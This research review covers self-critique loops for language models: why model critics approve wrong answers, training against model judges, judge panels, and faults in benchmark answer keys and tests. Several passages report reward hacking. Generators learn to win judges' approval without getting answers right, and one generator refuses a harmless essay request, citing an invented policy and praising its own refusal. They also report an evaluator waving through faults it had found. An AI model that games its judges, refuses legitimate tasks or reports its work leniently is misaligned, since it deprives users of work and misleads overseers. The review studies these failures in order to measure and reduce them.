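Both signals rose in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which studies autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical or logical language into a form that a proof-checking program can process. The paper scores each translation on whether the prover accepts it and on semantic fidelity, which is whether it still means the same as the original. Both measures are necessary because the prover can accept a formal statement that means something different from the original. Over successive rounds, prover acceptance never fell, and on ProofNet, a benchmark of mathematical statements, it barely rose after the fourth round. Fidelity also improved on the datasets written for Lean, a widely used proof checker. The improvement in fidelity is the more informative result because the method's theory already predicts that acceptance will not fall.

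The kind of feedback matters in the same task. *FormalRx* (2026) compared a critic that diagnoses what is wrong with a translation with one that only accepts or rejects it. On 100 problems, three rounds of revision raised the pass rate from 42% to 49% with the diagnosis and to 44% with the accept-or-reject verdict. The difference is five problems. Both figures count a problem as passed if it passed in any round, so neither could have gone down.

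Proof-writing systems have produced promising curves with a similar weakness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports better proofs as the model gets more attempts, up to eight, to revise its own work. The system's own verifier judges correctness for that curve, by majority vote over 32 analyses, so the curve shows rising approval but not how much the proofs improved. Human experts graded the system's proofs only on a different set of problems, and not round by round. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) has a better design. Its loop accepts a proof only if at least 60 of 64 verification attempts return a usable score and all of those scores are perfect. An independent jury of models then grades the accepted proofs. But the paper reports the jury's scores as a running total over all proofs accepted so far, which cannot fall from one round to the next. The average jury score of the newly accepted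 proofs in each round would show whether proofs accepted later score lower, as expected from the worked example.

Guo and colleagues found a way to improve the Atari programs' real performance as well as their apparent performance. Before replacing the current program, their system plays both versions in hidden games and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its change. On Breakout, with four models and the same number of proposed changes in each condition, the average final score was 7.7 without this check and 15.4 with it. A version that used only the agent's own tests to decide whether to keep the old program reached 13.9, so most of the improvement came from being able to reject a change and keep the old program, and the hidden games added a smaller amount. The hidden check could also be wrong. In one run, the system chose a new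 program whose real score was 13.8 over an old one that scored 17.6.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) is a counterexample to the code-agent study. Its agents repeatedly rewrote their own operating code, and a numerical grade determined which versions were kept. The paper applied the kernel test described above to 38 combinations of kernel and training task that were not used in the selection. Later versions of the agent had fewer optimisations that worked only in isolation. The experiment cannot determine which rewrites were responsible.

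### What the successful loops had in common

A loop that runs code improves both signals only if its check also covers what the user wants. The kernel timings and the visible tests in *SpecBench* were both executed, but both diverged from the real aim. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of broader coverage by adding visible tests that combined features. On a database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. More coverage seems to help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the signal.

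Another common element is feedback that contains information the generator lacked. *RefineBench* tests this by varying how much feedback models receive. After Claude Opus 4.1 received the checklist items it had failed, its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns. This gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same checklist produced both the feedback and the score. In a better test, Lee and colleagues passed on only half of the checklist. The models fixed most of what the feedback mentioned but struggled with the rest, because they had trouble finding mistakes on their own. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey covering dozens of papers, also concludes that the quality of a refinement loop depends on the quality of its feedback.

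Being able to return to an earlier draft also matters. The Atari agents lost good programs by overwriting them, and the box-drawing model would have done best by returning its first answer. When a loop always returns its last draft, the damage rate applies in every round, whereas a loop that can go back is harmed only when it wrongly selects the newer draft.

These comparisons are rough because the experiments differ in task, model and reference. Only a few changed one element and held the rest constant, as Jane Pan and colleagues did with shared context and Jin and colleagues did with the critic. Results may also depend on which critic is paired with which generator. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that edit code for diagrams, found that the same critic helped some generators and hindered others. It also found that false approvals caused harm by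 ending revision too soon, and it recommends testing a critic inside the loop as well as on its own.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested a current frontier model with another model as its critic. The medical and box-drawing studies used small open models, and the strongest models in *RefineBench* date from 2025. The newest models here, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked against tests rather than a model critic, and both have since been replaced by newer ones. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* and in the essay experiment, which suggests that current models would do better, but Iyengar found that critics miss more of the mistakes made by capable generators.

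The evidence also includes very few long tasks without a test suite. Agents commonly spend hours on research or analysis while a model judges their progress, but almost no experiments cover this use. Park and Choi's open-ended task is a rare exception, and the judge in it often accepted changes that made the work worse.

Research on open-ended writing has hardly advanced since the 2024 essays. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (November 2026) reported subject experts' ratings of answers that a model had revised, but the critiques also came from experts, so there was no model verdict to compare with their ratings. When the experts chose a critique-revised answer as the best, they said it needed no further work 52% of the time, compared with 42% for original answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

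The reporting gap is the easiest of these to fill, because anyone who has logged both signals already has the numbers. Most papers give an average score per round or the best score so far, and very few give the four-cell table for each round. Without that table, a reader cannot tell whether a flat reference score means the loop changed nothing or its repairs and damage cancelled out.

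## Why are model critics easy to satisfy, and what changes that?

A critic in a self-critique loop usually has the task and the draft but no answer key. It can either solve the task itself and compare answers, or judge whether the draft looks right. The second method is unreliable because language models write mistakes in the same fluent, orderly prose as correct work. Reading the draft also biases the critic towards the draft's conclusion, an effect Zhou calls anchoring. A critic that uses the same model as the generator tends to make the same mistakes, and models may overrate model-written work in general.

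### A model that trains on its own approval

Zhou measured the difference between looking right and being right by training a model against its own verdicts. The generator was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and then judged each answer without an answer key. Training pushed the model towards the answers it had approved and away from those it had rejected. The study's reference was a "hidden anchor", an exact comparison with the answer key that neither the generator nor the judge ever saw. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with anchoring.)

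The judge's pass rate on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20 (averages over three training runs with different random seeds). When Zhou continued to five rounds, the pass rate held at about 0.9 and accuracy still did not clearly change. The wrong answers the judge approved after training were shorter on average than those it approved before. They were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, so padding and odd formatting do not explain the higher pass rate.

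In a control run, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded matching the answer key instead of winning the judge's approval. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This shows that the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the algorithm or data alone.

The starting accuracy of 20% is artificially low because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a short trace. This left many wrong answers for the judge to approve, and the approval gap can never exceed the share of wrong outputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model got 89% right, self-training produced no inflation.

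### Other judges approve the same mistakes

The training rewarded only answers that satisfied Qwen3-4B. Zhou then had other judges, which were not used in training, evaluate the answers. The table gives each judge's false-approval rate, f, and discrimination, J, on the answers from before and after training.

| Judge | f before | f after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
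| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must approve | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

These figures come from the run in which the panel held up best. Across all three runs, the panel approved 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Even before training, the panel was stricter than Qwen3-4B alone but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since both had a J of 0.31. Adding J to f gives the true-approval rate t, which was 0.96 for Qwen3-4B and 0.75 for the panel. The panel's approval was slightly stronger evidence that an answer was right, because its ratio of t to f was 1.7 compared with 1.5, but the panel also rejected a quarter of the right answers.

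Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges approved from 41% to 73%. The false-approval rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%. The generator had learned to write wrong answers that judges in general are more likely to approve.

### Writing an answer before judging

Zhou also tried to fix the judge with a prompt that told it to solve the problem independently and to reject when uncertain. On a subset of 128 questions, it still approved wrong answers at a rate of 0.719. Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the draft, to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted an approval only if the answers matched. The false-approval rate fell to 0.012, or about one wrong answer in the sample.

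A judge that works out its own answer independently and approves only exact matches can approve a wrong draft only by making the same mistake. Its false-approval rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 0.07 here. The actual rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the judge's answers could not have been independent of the draft. This assumes the judge tried to solve the problem as the prompt told it to, but it may have skimmed instead.

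On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the draft gave similar results, approving 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When Zhou used this judge's verdict as the training reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Accuracy stayed flat, so the better judge prevented the inflation without making the generator more capable.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the set-up. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, while the generator, without its reasoning mode, solved 20%. A developer whose critic was that much better than the generator could drop the loop and return the critic's answer. In most loops the critic and generator have similar ability, so the critic will struggle with many of the questions the generator got wrong. Having the critic answer first should still help when wrong answers vary, because it would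 have to make the same mistake as the generator to approve a wrong answer.

*Do Before You Judge*, by Lin, Wei and colleagues, supports the general idea with a wider range of tasks. Across 11 models and 21 tasks, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly correlated with the ability to judge answers to it, mainly because the judges were sensitive to the responses they were judging. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference strengthened the correlation.

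### The best of 16 programs

A self-critique loop does not normally train its generator, so Zhou ran a second test without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and judged them without running them. Hidden unit tests provided the reference scores. With one program per problem, the model's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the test pass rate. When Zhou instead chose an approved program from the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose from 27% to 29%.

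Writing their own solution first helped only the judges that could solve the problems. It reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 points to 23. It increased the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64, because most of that model's solutions were wrong, so it had nothing reliable to compare with. The 14B model did no better than the 8B one.

The study tested only small, open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Its fix requires a final answer that a program can match, and Zhou leaves essays, plans and other open-ended work to future research. Inflation does not always occur. When Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and did not rise in the other two.

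### Errors the critic shares with the generator

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as both solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more often approved answers were right than unfiltered ones. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Across pairs of different models, verifiers approved more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the solver's.

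Stronger models gained least from checking themselves, and Lu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that these models already check their work as they write. They searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "let me check" and found unprompted checking in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its draft, the remaining mistakes are the ones its own checking missed.

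Favouritism could also explain this pattern, but it seems to account for less of it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) revisited experiments in which judges compared two answers and often voted for their own, even when it was worse. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge voted for the substitute almost as often, and 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. The judge was mostly guessing on questions it could not solve.

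Some real self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On competition maths, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, though this comes from only 20 questions. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such preference. The models were choosing between two answers, and a critic that approves or rejects a single draft might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that using a different model as the critic will not help much if that model also cannot do the task.

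### Generosity towards model-written work

A March 2026 report by an engineer at Anthropic describes a critic that found faults and then judged them leniently. The engineer was building systems in which Claude writes complete web applications over several hours. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator tested the running application by clicking through it with browser tools. The evaluator graded each stage against agreed criteria, 27 of them in one stage. If any grade fell below its threshold, the stage failed and the generator received the evaluator's findings.

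In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote the prompt to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

The report compares very few runs. The engineer tested the full system against a single agent on a request for a retro game maker. The single agent's game did not respond to input, while the full system's game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. The full system also had a planner, so the comparison cannot isolate the evaluator's contribution. The only reference score was the engineer's own opinion, and the report does not count false approvals before or after tuning. The report is good evidence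 that this kind of leniency occurs in a capable model, but weak evidence of how much the tuning reduced it.

### A separate, stronger or unrelated critic

The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. A separate critic can also start without the history of the loop, which had inflated scores in the essay-editing experiment. On one problem in *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system of language-model agents for open mathematical problems, a critic that had followed the whole process accepted seven successive versions of a proof that human referees judged incomplete. A fresh critic rejected all seven.

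Starting afresh does not give a critic knowledge it lacks. On another of the system's problems, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not prove. The researchers later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro, a much stronger model than any in Zhou's study. It partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recognised that the missing part was substantial and asked for major revisions.

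Making the critic larger brings only modest improvements. In Zhou's table, Qwen3-14B distinguishes right answers from wrong ones a little better than Qwen3-4B, but it still approved 77% of the wrong answers after training. Lu and colleagues found that larger verifiers were more accurate overall, but their false-approval rates did not change consistently with size, and often rose with it when verifiers judged models of their own family.

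Using a critic from a different model family than the generator is better supported. Lu and colleagues' results support it, and Zhou found that training a Qwen generator against a Llama judge left a gap of 0.40, compared with about 0.61 when the generator judged itself. The reduction is useful, but a large gap remains. It is also unclear how well this applies to the best current models, since Lu and colleagues tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

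### Several critics

A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. Nine judges at 0.39 are worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so no number of extra judges with the same correlation could bring this panel above about 2.6 votes.

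Results for other panels are similar. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

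Panels are still useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its individual judges. But these studies used fixed sets of items, whereas a loop keeps revising until the panel approves. Zhou's generator, trained against a three-judge panel, shows how much of a panel's advantage can disappear when outputs are optimized for its approval.

### Tools and stricter prompts

Tools let a critic observe things that the draft does not show. Anthropic's evaluator found that a music program's record button captured no sound and that users could not drag its audio clips, faults that someone reading the code might easily miss. The evaluator could not hear the music, so its feedback on musical taste was weak. Tools also do not stop a critic from being too generous, since in the early runs the evaluator dismissed problems it had found even with a browser. The report gives no error rates with and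 without the browser. The closest measurement is from Jin and colleagues, whose stricter critic re-examined the medical image before approving and made about half as many false approvals.

Prompts have less consistent effects. In Zhou's best-of-16 test, a strict prompt made Llama-3.1-8B approve too little, with an approval gap of −11 points. A lenient prompt gave a gap of +72 points with the same judge and programs. The judge's discrimination was close to zero under both prompts, so a prompt can evidently change how often a critic approves without improving its discrimination.

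*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* argues that no rubric or system message can fix a judge whose prompt closely mirrors the generator's, because the two miss the same faults. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the engineer at Anthropic got better verdicts by changing the prompt. Those changes may have worked because they addressed faults the evaluator had already identified. A prompt can tell a critic to take a fault seriously, but it is less likely to help the critic detect one it would otherwise miss.

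Another common suggestion is to ask the critic to reason step by step. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models.

### Critics trained on references

Developers can also use reference answers to train the critic, which then works without them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 critiques whose verdicts were correct. They tested it on AIME 2025, a hard high-school maths competition, with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator. The critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before fine-tuning. But revising with its feedback raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

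Tang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning and gave vague advice. Its verdict accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because if only 14.4% of the answers were right, a critic that rejected every answer would have been correct about 86% of the time.

They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for feedback that led the generator to a right answer. Accuracy after one revision reached 18.5% with the verdict reward alone and 21.2% when a second stage of training added the feedback reward. A stronger generator improved from 49.1% to 56.3%. The gains were smaller outside mathematics, at 3 or 4 points on programming problems and less than 1 point on graduate-level science questions.

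Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, arrived at a similar design in a different way. They compared it with CTRL, from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards a critic when the revised output is correct. Critique-RL first rewards only correct verdicts, then rewards correct revisions while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH benchmark.

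| Critic | Correct verdicts | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% |

The improvement was 13 points on MATH and 12 on GSM8K, but only 2 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where the fine-tuned critic lowered accuracy by 4 points. Xi and colleagues report the best result from each training run, which may slightly inflate the figures. The results are still the strongest evidence here that a developer can improve a critic's discrimination, but getting them required thousands of problems with known answers. Tang and colleagues also note the amount of computation involved, since the generator must produce several new solutions to compute each reward for feedback.

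### Reasoning judges as a training signal

When there is no answer key, a stronger model's opinion is a tempting substitute. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some scoring directly and others reasoning first. They then trained three generators to earn high scores from the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

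Every generator paired with a judge that did not reason ended up with very high scores from that judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving a judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each task raised its agreement with the larger model but did not prevent the fall.

The reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem, because both scores rose together. Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B generator trained against the smaller reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused the task. It wrote that a platform policy forbade the request, added text marking the end of its response, and then appended an assessment that the refusal was correct. One of the refused requests was for a 350-word essay about good habits.

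The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, the same generator beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. gpt-oss-120b still approved the pattern after the judge's prompt was rewritten to target it. The Qwen generators did worse on the benchmark, so the result depends on which model is being trained.

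The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary text did not predict these results. The 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and the 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet gpt-oss-120b gave their generators very different scores. Judges trained without access to the larger model's reasoning also failed in the usual way. The successful small judges may have learned the larger model's blind spots along with its reasoning. The study's gold standard was another critic, and only reading the outputs revealed that the scores were wrong.

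A self-critique loop applies much less pressure than 1,000 steps of training, but even in an ordinary loop the generator's draft may well include praise of its own quality. Removing such self-assessments before the critic reads the draft is a simple precaution.

### The price of strictness

A stricter critic rejects more right drafts as well as more wrong ones, and every right draft it sends back is open to damage. Zhou's two prompts for Llama-3.1-8B show the extremes, because the judge rejected nearly every program under the strict one and approved nearly every program under the lenient one. Suppose that revision repairs 20% of the wrong drafts it touches and damages 10% of the right ones, as in the earlier worked example. At the approval rates reported earlier for the two prompts, one round of revision has these effects:

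| First drafts that are right | Right after revision, lenient prompt | Right after revision, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% |

The strict prompt is much better when most drafts are wrong, but clearly harmful when most are right. In the first row, it helps mostly because it sends back almost every draft, rather than because it judges them well. Revising every draft once without a critic would do nearly as well.

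Xi and colleagues saw the same trade-off while training critics. When they rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, or the change in correctness, the critics became conservative and encouraged the generator to keep its answers, which reduced damage but repaired few mistakes. When the reward favoured corrections, the critics became aggressive, and the generator repaired more wrong answers but was also more likely to spoil right ones. Each time, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Directly rewarding correct verdicts improved both, so Critique-RL starts with that reward.

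A strict critic can also reject good work every time. On one problem in *ProofCouncil*, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. The zero approval rate was as uninformative about the proof's quality as the seven approvals were on the other problem.

The right level of strictness for a critic changes as generators improve. When an Anthropic engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead for tasks the new model could do reliably. It still caught real gaps in work at the edge of the model's ability, where more of the first drafts were wrong.

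## What can serve as a reference, and how reliable is it?

The last two sections used reference scores from answer keys, hidden tests and human ratings, and mostly treated them as correct. But a reference can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one, just as a critic can. Errors in the reference affect every figure that depends on it, including the critic's t and f.

### Answer keys

An answer key suits questions with one short correct answer, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or a person's name. A program finds the final answer in the output, puts it into a standard form so that "1/2" matches "0.5", compares it with the stored answer and marks it right or wrong. Scoring takes almost no effort once someone has written the key.

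Programs can make mistakes when finding a model's answer and matching it to the reference. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) showed that scores on multiple-choice questions depend on how the program extracts the chosen option from the model's text. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested math-verify, a popular rule-based matcher, on 2,000 answers, half of them right according to human annotators. It classified 86% of the numerical answers correctly, but only 55% of the multiple-choice answers and 52% of the free-text ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Math-verify is a tool for mathematics, so the low figures mainly reflect its use on answers it wasn't designed for.

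The answer key may be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from a set of school maths problems. Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and then buys 3 more, and the question asks how many he brought. The answer in the key is 9, but it should be 6. Other errors are clerical. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, found questions whose answer was B in the original source and C in the benchmark.

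### Executed tests

Tests work well as a reference for code and anything else a program can run. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The scorer applies the model's code change, called a patch, and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and is rerun to catch anything the patch breaks. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes. Each run needs computing time and a working copy of the project, but writing tests that fit the task takes more work.

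Tests can accept wrong patches because they cover only part of what the code does. SWE-bench runs only the test files that changed in the human fix, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. *SWE-Proof* (2026) had an automated auditor write new tests for patches that had passed everything in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that experts had screened. The auditor overturned 26.8% of these patches.

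Tests can also reject correct solutions. In a task described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

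Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests by covering more of the code each patch affects and by writing deliberately wrong patches for the new tests to catch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the researchers then found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the human fix. After they revised or removed those tests, the stronger suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (about 20%). Some of those rejections may be mistakes too. The same doubt applies to *SWE-Proof*, which counted a new test if the model's patch failed it and the human patch passed, because a legitimate alternative to the human patch could also fail such a test.

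### How often keys and tests are faulty

Four recent audits give a sense of scale. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had experts recheck Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark of academic questions. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed tasks from BIRD, which asks models to turn plain-language questions into database queries. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and later its recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

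| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | 1,143 needed repair (46%), and 689 more remain uncertain (28%) |
| BIRD | 200 random tasks out of 1,534 | 68 (34%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently | 82 (59%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, with close review of 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 (27%) according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 (34%) according to engineers |

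These percentages are not comparable because the auditors chose tasks in different ways. The 59% is high partly because OpenAI looked at tasks its model kept failing. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The count for Humanity's Last Exam appears to include questions where only the worked solution needed repair, which does not affect scores. The BIRD figure is the easiest to interpret because the sample was random. BIRD's maintainers reviewed the benchmark themselves in November 2025 and changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks.

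Finding the faults is much harder than counting them. A low-effort method is to check the questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for several statistics exams and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a larger version by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 69 where all 12 agreed on an answer that differed from the key. They could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all of them. But an earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set, and the models had unanimously opposed only 34 of them. Checking only unanimous disagreements would have missed 60% of the known errors.

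This method also can't detect a defective question that every model answers "correctly", as *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, notes about its own benchmark audit. Wrong answer keys that models have learned to reproduce therefore stay in the benchmark.

Statistical detection has a similar weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a benchmark of scanned document pages. An automated method estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, while human reviewers found the label wrong or were unsure about it on 11.8% of the pages. The automated method relies on a model trained on the same labels, so where the labels are consistently wrong, the model learns the mistake. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

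### Rubrics, ratings and later outcomes

Reports, essays and professional advice have no short answer to match, so an expert can write a model answer, or a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. A grader marks each rubric item as met or not met by the output. The score may be the share of items met, or a pass only if the output meets all of them, as in *RefineBench*. Writing a rubric takes expert time for every task, but the developer can reuse it on any number of outputs. A rubric fails when it leaves out something important, or when the grader reads its items too generously.

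With blind ratings, subject experts judge the outputs without knowing which configuration produced them or what the critic decided. The organiser removes identifying details, shuffles the outputs, gives each one to at least two raters and has another person settle disagreements. This suits work whose quality is clear to a qualified reader but hard to specify in advance. It is expensive because every new configuration needs new ratings. OpenAI calls the approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary in its description of GDPval, a benchmark of tasks written by professionals and graded by trained reviewers. Raters disagree and may favour polished text, but a model grader is not a safe replacement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an expert committee marked legal judgments that models had written for a Polish professional exam, and a model grader's marks differed substantially from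 the committee's.

Later events can also serve as a reference. For example, a forecast comes true, a customer reopens a support ticket, or a project's maintainers undo a code change. The developer logs each output, chooses a date and a definition of success in advance, and checks the records on that date. Outcomes are the closest reference to what users want, but they are slow, and luck or other people's work can change them. If only approved outputs go into use, rejected ones never have an outcome. The developer can then learn how many approved outputs failed, but not how many good ones the critic rejected, so t, f and J remain unknown.

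### Letting a model compare the output with the reference

Exact matching is too rigid for many answers, and human grading is too slow for many projects. The usual compromise is to give a model the question, the output and a reference answer, and ask whether the output agrees with the reference. The result is still a model's judgment, but the task is narrower than the critic's because the model only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether the output is right.

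The best general-purpose models were right about 96% of the time when comparing the 2,000 answers in *VerifyBench* with their references, while the rule-based matcher was right 67% of the time. Small models did much worse than the best models, with Llama-3.1-8B at 73%. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which strong models had disagreed, and the best score on that set was 88%.

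In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who created the MT-Bench set of multi-turn questions, found that GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 pairs of maths answers. It misjudged 3 when it first answered the question itself and used that answer as a reference. Because the judge wrote the reference, it has the same limit as in Zhou's best-of-16 test. Lin and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that a self-written reference improved judging on questions the judge could answer and worsened it on the rest.

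A reference from a stronger source helps weak judges most. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better of two answers. With a standard prompt, the models agreed with people 72.3% of the time. Adding an answer written by GPT-4o to the prompt, with little guidance on how to use it, raised agreement to between 74% and 75%. Explicit instructions on how to compare the answers with the reference raised it to 79.1%. The best method that didn't use GPT-4o's answers reached 74.6%, so the reference added about 4.5 points, less than the paper's headline gain of 6.8. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

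The benefit of a reference also depends on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured judges by balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On questions with one correct answer, a reference raised the judge's score from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct output repeats the reference. On summaries of news articles, a judge with a reference summary scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with no evidence. The judge treated correct sentences as errors when they weren't in the reference summary, which was only one of the acceptable summaries. Giving the judge the article instead raised its score to 0.769, so the source document is a much better reference for checking a summary than another summary is.

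### When the reference is wrong

Experiments have found that judges given a faulty reference sometimes follow it and sometimes overrule it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they received. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected outputs that matched the false answer. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, which makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that this is a fundamental limitation of model judges. One Qwen model also lost far less in its reasoning version than without reasoning.

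*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found the opposite when judges checked the values that an agent passes to a software tool, such as a date or an account number. Replacing one reference value with a wrong one reduced four judges' acceptance of the correct value by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. The results probably differ because a model learns about science in training but not about a customer's account number. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews this research and similarly concludes that the effect depends on the task and on the form of the misleading signal.

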